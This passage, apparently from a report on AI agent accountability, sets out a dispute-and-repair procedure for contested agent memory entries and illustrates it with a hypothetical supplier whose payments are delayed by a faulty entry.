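The people affected also need a way to object. Chen, Feng and colleagues argue that a user, an operator or an auditor should be able to challenge an entry and start a repair, or reopen one that the company considers finished. They describe a dispute in roughly these steps:

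1. The company stops the agent from acting on the disputed entry, or limits how far it can rely on it.
2. The person attaches evidence for the correction.
3. A reviewer checks which derived entries the repair covered and, if the company deleted anything, whether the deletion worked.
4. The company gives the person a record of the outcome.

They add that fully working arrangements of this kind are rare.

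Supplier A doesn't use the agent and can't see its memory store. It knows only that its payments arrive late. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that outsiders like this need a way to challenge an agent's actions without access to an employee's agent console. A challenge should start from an identifier for the action, and the organization should state who reviews challenges, what evidence it keeps and what remedies it offers.

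Each payment notice could include a reference number and the address of a person who handles disputes. When Supplier A complained about its first late payment, that person could look up the payment, find the memory entry that led to it and suspend the procedure before the next invoice. A supplier whose new bank details were lost in a reset to 2 March could use the same address to ask the company to reopen the repair.
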